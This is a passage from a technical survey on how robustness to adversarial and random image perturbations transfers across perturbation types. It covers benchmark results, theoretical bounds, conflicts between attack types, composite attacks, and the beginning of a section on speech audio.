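A model's average accuracy over unseen attacks can rise even if it still fails against one of them. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) measures average and worst-case performance for 16 CIFAR-10 models, using nine attack types at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. Like ImageNet-UA, the benchmark divides a model's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a specialist for that attack. This competitiveness ratio is expressed as a percentage.

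The best average ratio was 67.76, from a model trained with Madaan and colleagues' learned noise and extra data. The best worst-case ratio was 3.30, from perceptual adversarial training with the penalty on unstable features. No specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, so a ratio of 3.30 means this model got at most 3.3% of images right under its worst attack. All 16 models therefore did worse in the worst case than random guessing among the ten classes, which would get 10% right. An attacker who could choose a different attack for each image would lower accuracy at least as much as the worst single attack.

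Some of these failures occur because the test attacks are stronger than those used in training. The model with the second-best average trained on L2 noise up to a limit of 0.5, and its training included less than 3% of the test attacks. L2 noise makes up 11% of the test, so most of the L2 attacks in the test were stronger than any the model had trained on. A very low worst-case ratio can therefore come from a type of attack that the model trained on only at other strengths.

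But the type of perturbation clearly matters too. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to defend against. No model averaged a ratio above 38.48 on elastic warping or above 50.35 on the smoother warping that Xiao and colleagues introduced, and the three models with the best overall averages were not the best on either.

The usual ways of improving a model helped the average more than the worst case. For perceptual training, a million synthetic images raised the average ratio but left the worst case about the same. Training for more epochs generally raised the average but lowered the worst case, because robustness to elastic warping declined. A developer who uses the average to decide when to stop training could therefore reduce worst-case robustness.

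### Random corruptions and the importance of resemblance

Robustness can fail to carry over to a new perturbation even when nobody searches for the worst case. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch on distorted images in 16 everyday categories. The networks consistently did better than people when tested on the same distortion they were trained on. The study also compared salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, with uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. People see little difference between the two, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was at chance level (6.25%) on uniform noise.

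That result is a warning against judging resemblance by eye. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured resemblance using a neural network instead. For a transformation $t$, they computed the average change it causes in the network's last hidden layer:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right]$$

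They then defined the distance between a training augmentation and a test corruption as the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest of many augmentation samples:

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\left\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \right\|$$

Here $A$ is a sample of 100,000 augmentations and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption. Suppose an augmentation program usually changes colours but occasionally overlays shifted copies of the image. The overlaid copies look like motion blur, so the minimum distance is small even though the program's average effect is nothing like motion blur.

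Mintun and colleagues took nine simple transformations, trained a CIFAR-10 model with each of the 512 possible subsets, and tested the models on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the corruptions, models trained on transformations closer to the corruption tended to make fewer errors on it, with a rank correlation above 0.6 between distance and error. Distance predicted error poorly for brightness, possibly because brightness varies so much from image to image.

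If a method succeeds because its augmentations resemble the test corruptions, its benchmark score can overstate its robustness to other corruptions. Mintun and colleagues checked this with ten new corruptions chosen to be far from the usual ones. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on the new set, though some still beat ordinary training. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also warns that training on common corruptions can overfit to particular types, and uses the same ten corruptions in its experiments.

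This also weakens some evidence for learned perturbation sets. The three corruptions that Wong and Kolter held out of training came from the same categories as some of the training corruptions, so one would expect good results on them because of the resemblance.

Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) and gradually reduced the share of noise. Error on noisy images stayed low until the noise had almost disappeared from training. A model may therefore need only a few examples close to each corruption, which would favour training on a long list of them. The same may not hold for adversarial attacks. When Laidlaw and colleagues chose among four attacks at random during training, warping came up about a quarter of the time, yet the model gained little robustness to it.

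### The 2025 study of 23 perturbation types

Many developers now start from a pre-trained model and fine-tune it, which could change how well robustness carries over. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested this on six small image datasets. It combined 40 pre-trained models with two adversarial losses and three fine-tuning procedures, giving 240 combinations per dataset. Every fine-tuning run used only L-infinity noise with a limit of 4/255.

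The test used 23 perturbation types. Twelve were attacks, four in each of the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, and eleven were random corruptions such as snow, blur and JPEG compression. The study grouped the attacks by norm, put the corruptions in a fourth group, and treated unaltered images as a fifth.

The results were better than expected from the older benchmarks. On two of the six datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite photographs, the best model scored above 80% in all five groups. The best combination overall was ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network, with supervised pre-training and the TRADES loss, which penalises differences between a model's predictions on original and altered images. Updating all the parameters for 50 epochs worked much better than updating only the last layer or stopping after five epochs.

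Models that were more accurate in one group tended to be more accurate in the others. The mean absolute rank correlation between groups was 0.795 (1 is a perfect relationship). It was 0.850 for large networks and 0.611 for small ones.

That correlation can be high even when very little robustness carries over. For example, if three models score 80%, 60% and 40% under L-infinity noise and 12%, 8% and 4% under L1 noise, the rank correlation is 1. The measure also takes absolute values, so a consistent trade-off between two groups would raise it. And since accuracy on unaltered images is one of the groups, some of the correlation may reflect that some models are better classifiers.

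The test also included no adversarial search outside the Lp balls. Warping appeared only as a random corruption, so the test had no equivalent of the attacks that did the most damage on MultiRobustBench. The study is good evidence that fine-tuning on L-infinity noise can protect against other noise and common corruptions when training data are scarce, but it doesn't show whether that protection extends to adversarial attacks outside the Lp balls. The main experiments on Calibrated Adversarial Sampling don't show whether robustness carries over to attacks left out of training either, because they used the same 21 attacks for training and testing.

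### When a smaller set should generalise to a larger one

Dai and colleagues asked in 2022 whether theory could predict when robustness carries over. Their penalty on variation, the average distance that an attacker can put between a model's features $h$ for two versions of an image, rests on a bound. If $S$ is the perturbation set used in training and $T$ a larger set that contains it, the average worst-case losses over the two sets, $L_S$ and $L_T$, satisfy

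$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h, T)$$

The constant $\sigma$ limits how fast the class scores change with the features, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss changes with the class scores.

The bound holds because $T$ contains both the original image and the altered version with the highest loss, so on average their features are at most $V(h,T)$ apart. The loss on the altered version therefore exceeds the loss on the original by at most $\rho\sigma V(h,T)$. Since $S$ also contains the original, the loss on the original is at most the worst loss in $S$.

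The bound is weak in practice. If the class scores themselves serve as the features, $\sigma$ is 1, and for cross-entropy loss $\rho$ is $\sqrt 2$. With $L_S = 0.2$ and a variation of 0.1, $L_T$ is at most 0.34. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the bound guarantees only that the model gets at least half the images right. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose.

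Penalising variation over the training set also helps only if some rule links it to variation over $T$:

$$V(h,T) \le s\big(V(h,S)\big), \qquad s(0) = 0$$

The function $s$, which Dai and colleagues call an expansion function, must work for every model under consideration, increase with its input, and approach zero as its input does. If such a function exists, pushing variation over $S$ towards zero also pushes variation over $T$ towards zero.

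Often no function $s$ with $s(0)=0$ can bound a feature's variation over $T$ in terms of its variation over $S$. Suppose $S$ contains an image and its mirror image, and $T$ also contains recoloured versions. The average amount of red doesn't vary over $S$, because mirroring doesn't change it, but it does vary over $T$. Any such bound would require its variation over $T$ to be zero. Stability under one kind of change therefore doesn't imply stability under another unless something rules out features like this one.

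Even for Lp noise and linear features, Dai and colleagues' proof that a suitable function exists requires that the features not be vastly more sensitive in some directions than in others. For neural networks, they could only measure the relationship. They computed variation for 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 models for each of two kinds of training noise, and in every case a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded variation over the larger set. Those larger sets contained only L2 and L-infinity noise, so the measurements don't cover warping or colour changes.

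The theory led to a training method, variation regularisation, which adds a penalty to the usual worst-case loss:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \;+\; \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2$$

The first term penalizes wrong answers on altered images, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes differences between their features. Training is slower because it needs a second gradient search to look for the two altered versions whose features are furthest apart.

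The table shows results with ordinary Lp training. An image counts in the warping column only if the model withstands both warping and the training noise. The union adds stronger noise and recolouring to these. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and training noise | Penalty | Unaltered images | Training noise | Warping | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | no | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
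| CIFAR-10, L2 | yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | no | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | no | 54.9% | 22.7% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | yes | 49.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| ImageNette, L-infinity | no | 80.6% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 25.7% |
| ImageNette, L-infinity | yes | 78.0% | 50.8% | 42.4% | 31.8% |

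When the model trained on CIFAR-10 with L2 noise, the penalty raised accuracy under warping from under 1% to 34%, even though the model never trained on warped images. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about three points. This result goes further than the theory, which doesn't establish any link between L2 noise and warping in a neural network. On CIFAR-100, however, the penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images by six points and raised accuracy against the union of attacks by only one. Even in the best CIFAR-10 result in the table, the model fails on seven out of eight images when the attacker can choose the attack.

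### Choosing perturbations from a table of transfer results

A developer could use transfer results to choose which perturbations to train on. The calculation below is only an illustration and uses figures from Laidlaw and colleagues, who did not propose it. Each row is an ImageNet-100 model trained on one perturbation type, and each column is a test attack.

| Trained on | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | Mean |
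|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| L2 | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 39.5% |
| JPEG | 13.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% | 22.3% |
| Warping | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 15.1% |
| Recolouring | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 13.9% |

Let $a_{ij}$ be the accuracy of the model trained on type $i$ under attack $j$. The score of a selection $P$ is the mean, over the five attacks, of the best accuracy that any member of $P$ gives:

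$$F(P) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\max_{i \in P} a_{ij}$$

The developer starts with the type that has the highest score alone and keeps adding whichever type raises the score most. L2 noise comes first, with 39.5%. Warping comes second, because it raises the warping column from 22.8% to 65.3% and leaves the others alone:

$$\frac{46.1 + 41.0 + 56.6 + 65.3 + 31.2}{5} = 48.0$$

Adding recolouring second would have given a score of 47.2%, JPEG distortion 43.2% and L-infinity noise 42.7%. L-infinity training has the second-highest mean of any single type, yet it is the worst second choice because L2 training already provides most of the same robustness. The same procedure next adds recolouring, which raises the score to 55.7%, then JPEG distortion (59.3%) and finally L-infinity noise (61.2%). The first two or three choices bring most of the benefit.

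The ranking depends on the test attacks. Warping is second, ahead of recolouring by less than a point, so slightly different attack strengths could reverse them. The test favours L2 training because two of the five attacks are Lp noise and L2 training also works well against a third, JPEG distortion. If the test had included three kinds of colour change, recolouring might have come first.

A single model trained on the chosen types may also fall short of the score $F$. For each attack, $F$ uses the accuracy of whichever specialist does best, but a deployed system has to handle every attack, and which one it will face isn't known in advance. A single model has to divide its training and capacity among the types, and training against one can reduce resistance to another. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained one model on all five types, choosing an attack at random at each step, its mean accuracy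 was 32.0%, about half of the 61.2% that the calculation gives and lower than with L2 training alone.

Random choice was a poor strategy in their experiments, so that comparison exaggerates the problem. On CIFAR-10, where they also tried better strategies, the same calculation for four attacks gives 53.9%. Averaging the loss over all four attacks reached 41.2%, almost 13 points lower. The score is useful for deciding which combinations to try, but it doesn't predict how well they will work.

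It also provides no information about attacks missing from the table. One way to see this is to remove an attack from both the possible choices and the tests, pick the best two types from the rest, and look up how they do on the removed attack.

| Attack removed | Best two choices | Score on the other four | Accuracy on the removed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | L2, warping | 48.5% | 46.1% |
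| L2 | JPEG, warping | 43.7% | 1.8% |
| JPEG | L2, warping | 45.9% | 56.6% |
| Warping | L2, recolouring | 53.3% | 22.8% |
| Recolouring | L2, warping | 52.3% | 31.2% |

The scores on the remaining attacks are between 43% and 54%, but accuracy on the removed attack ranges from 1.8% to 56.6%. A developer who did not know about L2 noise would have chosen JPEG distortion and warping, seen a respectable score, and would not have known that the selection offered almost no protection against L2 noise. The same could happen with fog, pixelation and coloured polygons, which are missing from the full table.

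### A held-out test that would settle coverage

A selection's coverage must be tested on perturbations that had no influence on how the model was built. The developer would first finish the model, including every choice of strength, weight and stopping time, and a separate group would then pick the test attacks. Keeping those attacks out of the training data isn't enough, since a developer who adjusts $\lambda$ until the score on a held-out attack improves has used that attack to build the model.

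The test should use whole families of perturbations that were left out of training. If training includes Gaussian blur, motion blur is a weak test because it belongs to the same family. Mintun and colleagues' distance measure could help identify families far from all those in training, but Geirhos and colleagues' noise experiment is a reason to include some that only look close. Each family needs an effective search method and a range of strengths, with limits based on what people can still recognise.

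Three comparisons would make the result meaningful. A model trained only on L2 noise, with the same starting network and the same amount of computation, would show whether selecting perturbations adds anything. Models trained specifically on each held-out family would show how much robustness was possible. Union accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly under every held-out family, would reveal a catastrophic weakness to one family that an average could hide.

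The number of families matters more than the number of images, because a million images under one kind of fog give a precise result for that fog only. Suppose the separate group compiles a large pool of families, draws some at random, and counts the model as passing a family if it keeps at least half of the specialist's accuracy. By the same arithmetic as for random samples, 29 passes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than 10% of the families in the pool. With the nineteen attacks from the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, the bound would be about 15%, even if they were a random draw and the model passed all of them.

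## Conflicts between perturbation types and attacks that combine them

Training against more types of perturbation does not always make a model safer, because training against one type can weaken the model against another, and an attacker can combine types that the model resists only one at a time.

### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if no model can beat guessing against both. For a task with two equally common classes, this means that every classifier $f$ satisfies

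$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R(f; S_1) + R(f; S_2)\big) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $R(f; S)$ is the error rate under the worst perturbation in the set $S$.

They proved that such pairs exist by constructing a simple task in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Each input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with high probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak features, which follow a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1. The mean is tiny, with $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$, so one weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of thousands is reliable.

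With 10,000 weak features and $\alpha = 2$, $\eta$ is 0.02. For an input labelled $+1$, the weak features sum to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time. L-infinity noise of size $2\eta = 0.04$ can lower the average sum to −200, which cuts accuracy to 2.3%, but it hardly changes the strong feature. L1 noise with a total size of 2 can turn the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$, but it can lower the sum of the weak ones by only 2. A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature to resist L-infinity noise and on the weak ones to resist L1 noise.

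Theorem 1 shows that no compromise between the two works. For noise of exactly these sizes, every classifier has

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R(f; S_\infty) + R(f; S_1)\big) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The proof uses one attack of each kind. The L-infinity attack takes an input labelled $+1$ and shifts its weak features until they look like those of class $-1$. The L1 attack takes an input labelled $-1$ and reverses its strong feature. Both attacks produce the same distribution of inputs, with a strong feature typical of $+1$ and weak features typical of $-1$. Any label the classifier assigns to such an input is correct under one attack and wrong under the other, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to 1.

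Theorem 2 covers rotations and shifts. The features now form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions. (The strong feature also follows a normal distribution in this version.) A classifier can ignore those positions, but then it relies on weak features that L-infinity noise can reverse. If it uses the strong feature instead, the attacker can hide that feature among the weak ones. The result is

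$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R(f; S_\infty) + R(f; S_{RT})\big) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} - O(1/\sqrt{N})$$

so the best possible average gets closer to guessing as $N$ grows. Shifts of up to three pixels give 49 positions. For that case, with $\alpha = 2$ and at least 200 features, Tramèr and Boneh found one classifier with less than 10% error under noise and another with less than 10% under shifts. They estimated that no single classifier can have an average error much below 42.5%.

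These theorems don't show that natural images behave the same way, and Tramèr and Boneh say that their distributions are much simpler than real data. The first proof needs noise strong enough to make inputs from opposite classes indistinguishable. For noise in two norms, a developer can check whether that happens. An L-infinity alteration of image $x$ can coincide with an L1 alteration of image $x'$ only if

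$$\sum_i \max\big(|x_i - x'_i| - \epsilon_\infty,\; 0\big) \le \epsilon_1$$

With the common CIFAR-10 limits of 8/255 and 12, the two images could differ by an average of at most about 9 steps per value on the 0 to 255 scale. A photograph of a cat and one of a truck are very unlikely to be that similar. If real models still show a conflict, the cause is probably something else, such as the features they learn. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that models rely on superficial statistics that share some properties with their invented task.

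### The cost of joint robustness

Perturbation types do conflict in real models. Tramèr and Boneh compared specialists, each trained on one perturbation type, with models trained on several. The middle column below shows the accuracy of the weakest specialist, which is the highest union accuracy we could expect if the types did not conflict. The last column is for a model trained on the worst attack for each image.

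| Dataset and attacks | Weakest specialist | Joint model, union |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity noise and rotation with shifts | 91.4% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 noise | 66.2% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity noise and rotation with shifts | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| MNIST, L1, L2 and L-infinity noise | 71.8% | 52.4% |

They put the usual increase in error at 5 to 10 points, which matters but is much smaller than the increase in the invented task. On CIFAR-10 with two kinds of noise, the joint model's average accuracy was 64.1%, only three points above its union accuracy. The model therefore classified most images correctly under both kinds of noise or under neither, which suggests that some images are easier to classify robustly.

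The last row is much worse, partly because training masked the gradients that the attack relies on. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, and L-infinity noise can raise them to at most 0.3. A model trained on that noise learns filters that output nothing until a pixel passes 0.3. An L1 or L2 attack can push a few pixels past this threshold, but the gradient through the filters is zero below it, so a gradient search can't find which pixels to push.

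The model trained only on L-infinity noise kept 78.1% accuracy under a gradient attack in the L2 norm, but only 14.0% under a gradient-free attack. Models trained on all three norms also learned to block gradient attacks without becoming equally robust to gradient-free ones. The joint model in the table, for example, scored 75.7% under the gradient attack and 59.7% under the gradient-free one. During training, the L1 and L2 attacks found too few errors to push the model toward real robustness in those norms. The 52.4% therefore reflects weak training attacks as well as any conflict between the norms. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks, which would take much more computation.

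### Fine-tuning on one attack after another

Wang and colleagues looked for conflicts among a wider range of perturbation types before they designed CAS, their method for choosing which attack to train on next. They started with a CIFAR-10 model trained on L-infinity noise and fine-tuned it on each attack in turn, for three epochs at a time. After each round they recorded the change in robust accuracy under every attack.

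The changes in their main matrix add up to −0.355, where 0.01 is one percentage point. Those in a more complete matrix, with eleven attacks, add up to −1.578, an average loss of 1.3 percentage points per entry. The table below shows the average for each row of the eleven-attack matrix.

| Fine-tuned on | Mean change over eleven attacks |
|---|---|
| Gabor noise | +6.5 points |
| L1 noise | +5.3 |
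| L-infinity noise | +2.8 |
| L2 noise | +1.8 |
| Elastic warping | −0.3 |
| Blur | −0.5 |
| Fog | −2.0 |
| Snow | −3.4 |
| Pixelation | −4.6 |
| JPEG distortion | −9.0 |
| Wood grain | −10.8 |

Training on Lp noise improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to Lp noise. Transfer was also asymmetric between Lp norms, where L-infinity training raised L2 robustness by 7.7 points and L2 training lowered L-infinity robustness by 10.5. This seems to contradict the earlier ImageNet-100 benchmark, where L2 training carried over better than L-infinity training. But Wang and colleagues' model began with L-infinity robustness, so it had more of that robustness to lose.

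Each round appears to have started from the previous round's model, which makes the rows hard to compare. Gabor training may have raised robustness so much partly because it restored robustness that earlier rounds had destroyed. Pixelation training even lowered robustness to pixelation, and Wang and colleagues think this may be because the loss surface was still rough so early in fine-tuning.

They blame most of the damage on parameter drift. Suppose the model has trained on one attack and now moves its parameters by $\Delta\theta$ to resist a second. Under a local approximation, the average loss over both attacks still falls if

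$$\|\Delta\theta\| < \frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\mathrm{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

Here $\nabla R_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the gradient of that average loss, $\psi$ is its angle to the second attack's gradient, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of the average loss. The angle must be below 90 degrees. If the gradient has length 0.5, $\cos\psi$ is 0.6 and the curvature is 10, a move shorter than 0.06 is safe, but a longer one may raise the average loss. The formula treats the whole second round as one small step along the gradient, so it is better as an explanation than as a way to set the length of training.

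Drift is a much milder problem than mutual exclusivity because frequent switching can limit it. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' fixed-order baseline switched attacks frequently and gained almost as much average robustness as CAS. Most of the losses in the matrix therefore look like forgetting.

As the list of attacks for CAS grew, average robustness rose and Lp robustness fell slightly, but the effect on robustness to semantic attacks varied by group. Robustness to glitches, kaleidoscope patterns and blur clearly improved when those attacks were added, while robustness to snow, Gabor noise and JPEG distortion barely changed when other attacks were added. Adding edge, fog and texture attacks slightly reduced robustness to wood grain, warping and pixelation.

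The average includes the attacks that Wang and colleagues added, so a developer concerned mainly with pixel noise could get slightly worse results with the longer list of attacks.

### Mixing noise with rotation

Union accuracy is measured against an attacker who can choose a different attack for each image but can't combine attacks on the same image. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who combines two perturbation types, allocating a share $\beta$ of the perturbation budget to one and $1-\beta$ to the other. Against a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of Lp noise gives the attacker no advantage, because the effect of the mixture is a weighted average of the separate effects.

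Rotation breaks this argument because its damage isn't proportional to its size. Suppose a linear classifier gives an image a score of 1.1, and any positive score is correct. The full noise budget lowers the score by 1, and so does the most damaging shift, so neither alone changes the answer. But that shift may need only to swap the strong feature with its neighbour, which uses 2 of the 49 positions in the budget, or about 4%. The attacker can use the other 96% for noise and lower the score by 1.96, to −0.86. By Theorem 4, this kind of mixture is strictly stronger than choosing the better of the two attacks, for linear classifiers that give the strong feature the most weight.

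Neural networks behaved similarly in the experiments. These are the models trained on the worst attack for each image.

| Dataset and attacks | Either attack | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity noise and rotation with shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity noise and rotation with shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Faint noise is just as hard to see on a rotated photograph as on an upright one, so there seems to be little reason to make the attacker split a budget between noise and rotation. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) allowed both attacks at full strength in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*. They proved that in a version of the invented task, no linear classifier can beat guessing against this attacker if the strong feature can move to an eighth of the positions. Without an attack,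 a linear classifier can exceed 99% accuracy on the same task.

They then trained CIFAR-10 models with the TRADES loss. They combined the attacks by choosing the worst of ten random rotations and shifts and running a noise attack on the result.

| Trained on | Unaltered images | Either attack | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 84.9% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Worse of noise and rotation | 84.7% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
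| Both together | 82.8% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| Random choice of noise, rotation or both | 83.7% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

The model in the second row looks robust until the attacks are combined, when its accuracy falls from 49.9% to 14.3%. Adding the combination to a random list raised accuracy under the combined attack to 35.3%. It lowered accuracy by about one point on unaltered images and by less than one point under either attack alone, so the longer list was clearly worthwhile in this case.

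In the third row, training on the random list gave 16 points better protection against the combined set than training on the combined set alone. This is surprising because the combined set contains both of the others, since the attacker can choose zero rotation or zero noise, so training on it alone should protect best against it. The data can't explain the gap, because both models learned from the same images, and network size is an unlikely cause. The cause must lie in the training procedure, perhaps in the crude search for a bad rotation or in overfitting to the hardest images.

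### Training on composite attacks

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, chained six components: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation of up to 10 degrees and L-infinity noise. Their attack applies the components one after another, uses gradient steps to set the strength of each, and searches for a damaging order.

Six components have 720 possible orders, too many to try for every batch. Hsiung and colleagues use a table of weights instead, in which $z_{ij}$ is the weight of component $j$ at position $i$, and every row and column adds up to 1. At each position they blend the outputs of all the components:

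$$x^{(i)} = \sum_j z_{ij}\, A_j\big(x^{(i-1)}; \delta_j\big)$$

$A_j$ applies component $j$ with strength $\delta_j$. If rotation has a weight of 0.7 at the first position and hue has 0.3, the first blend is 70% rotated image and 30% recoloured image. The blend serves only to make the loss change smoothly with the weights. The attack follows the gradient to raise the loss, rescales the rows and columns of the weight matrix, and uses a standard assignment algorithm to convert the weights into a definite order. It then applies the components in that order, without blending.

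Generalised adversarial training (GAT) trains on these composite images in the usual min-max loop. Training from scratch was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned models that already resisted L-infinity noise. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for one network type. The last two columns use the searched order.

| Training | Unaltered images | L-infinity noise | Five semantic components | All six |
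|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity noise | 87.0% | 49.2% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Perceptual, classifier's own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| GAT, random order | 82.3% | 38.7% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| GAT, searched order | 82.1% | 41.9% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

GAT tripled accuracy under the semantic components compared with L-infinity training and raised accuracy under all six components from 3.7% to 21.8%. It also lowered robustness to L-infinity noise by about seven points and accuracy on unaltered images by five. On ImageNet, GAT with random orders raised accuracy under all six from 2.8% to 11.8% but lowered L-infinity robustness from 28.9% to 20.9%. Conversely, the model trained only on L-infinity noise did much worse than the ordinary model on the semantic components.

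Perceptual training gave almost no protection, which weakens the case for training on one broad set. The test was harsh, though, because hue could shift to any value, and many of the images were probably far outside the perceptual set.

Noise remains the hardest component to withstand. On ImageNet, GAT scored 51.0% against hue alone, 38.9% against all five semantic components, and 11.8% when noise was added to those five. Engstrom and colleagues showed that gradient methods can't reliably find the worst rotation, so even these scores may be too high. Hsiung and colleagues found that their search beat a grid over the five semantic components, but a grid over five parameters has to be coarse.

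The order in which perturbations are applied matters more for attacking than for training. The ImageNet model trained on L-infinity noise misclassified 58.2% of the images it had originally classified correctly when the attack changed contrast and then added noise, but 48.8% when the order was reversed. Jordan and colleagues found that order made no significant difference. The results probably differ because they optimised all the parameters together, whereas Hsiung and colleagues tune one component at a time, so noise added last can be fitted to the already altered image.

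Searching for the order during training raised accuracy against the full attack by three points but increased training time from 16 hours to 28. Searching for the strengths mattered more. A model trained on semantic changes with random strengths and orders, followed by ordinary adversarial training, had 9.8% accuracy under all six components, while GAT with random orders had 20.1% on the same type of network.

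Training on a long list of perturbations still does not typically include combinations of them. Wang and colleagues left combinations out of CAS and name them as a direction for future research.

### Data, capacity or optimiser

A conflict between two perturbation types could come from the data, from a network too small to resist both, or from training that fails to find a good solution. Developers would collect more images in the first case, build a larger network in the second, and change the training method in the third.

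Tramèr and Boneh's joint CIFAR-10 models reached 100% accuracy on the training set but did worse on new images, which is some evidence that they did not lack capacity. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the models memorised images because they failed to find features robust to both attacks. To test whether more data would help, a developer could train joint models and specialists on training sets of increasing size. If the gap between them shrinks, the amount of data is at least part of the cause. If the gap stays the same, even though people still label the attacked images correctly, the data are probably not the cause.

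A test of capacity should vary network width and measure training accuracy under attacks stronger than those used in training. The stronger attacks are essential because gradient masking can make a model appear to have fitted the training set when it has not. If the joint model is less accurate than the specialists on the training images, and wider networks close the gap, limited capacity is the likely cause.

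To show that the optimiser is at fault, one needs a solution that is known to exist but that training fails to find. Tramèr and Boneh describe one for CIFAR-10. In their experiments, rotating or shifting an image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a simple program could check for these pixels and send the image to a model trained for rotations and shifts if it finds them, or to a model trained for noise if it doesn't. By their figures, this pair would average about 77% accuracy over the two attacks, compared with 73.0% for the single model trained to do well on average.

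The pair has twice the capacity of the single model, so the comparison doesn't prove that the optimiser is the problem. A developer could settle this by training one network of the original size to copy the pair's outputs on attacked images. If the copy also averages 77% on new images, the original network was large enough and its training missed a solution it could represent. If the copy fails, the developer would need to repeat the test with a network twice as large before concluding that the optimiser is the problem.

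## How the choice works for speech and other audio

Developers of speech recognisers mostly choose training perturbations by random sampling. They blank out parts of recordings, mix in noise and simulate room acoustics. Researchers have studied adversarial training far less for audio than for images.

### Acoustic changes that keep the words the same

Playing a sentence faster, louder or through a bad telephone line does not change its words. Some of these transformations have one or two parameters, and others have no usable formula.

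| Change | What describes it | Where a developer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness | one gain | formula |
| Speed, tempo or pitch | one factor each | formula |
| Muffling | a cut-off frequency | formula |
| Lossy compression | a format and a bit rate | encoding software |
| Single echo | a delay and a loudness | formula |
| Background noise | a noise level and the noise itself | recordings |
| Room echo | thousands of numbers | recordings or a simulator |
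| Accent or voice | no agreed parameters | recordings or a speech generator |

Developers usually describe background noise with one number, the signal-to-noise ratio. At 10 decibels, the speech has ten times the power of the noise. But traffic and a second conversation at the same level are very different problems for a recogniser, so developers also need a varied collection of noises.

Room echo is harder. A room's response $r$ is what a microphone would pick up after one sharp click, including every reflection from the walls. Software puts a recording $x$ into that room by adding up delayed copies of it:

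$$x_{\text{room}}(t) = \sum_{s\ge 0} r(s)\,x(t-s)$$

For a single echo, only two values of $r$ are non-zero. A real half-second response has 8,000 values at the common rate of 16,000 samples per second, and 8,000 numbers chosen at random would almost always sound like noise instead of a room.

A simulator reduces the problem to a few physical quantities. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used one that takes ten numbers, which give the room's dimensions, the positions of the sound source and microphone, and the time the echo takes to die away. A grid with ten levels of each number would contain ten billion rooms. They drew 1,000 rooms at random and kept another 100 for testing. The statistical guarantees for random sampling apply here only to rooms that resemble the simulator's.

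Accent and voice can't be reduced this way, and whether changing them also changes the right answer depends on the task. A new voice doesn't change the right answer for a system that transcribes speech, but it does for one that identifies the speaker.

### Auditory masking as a perceptual limit

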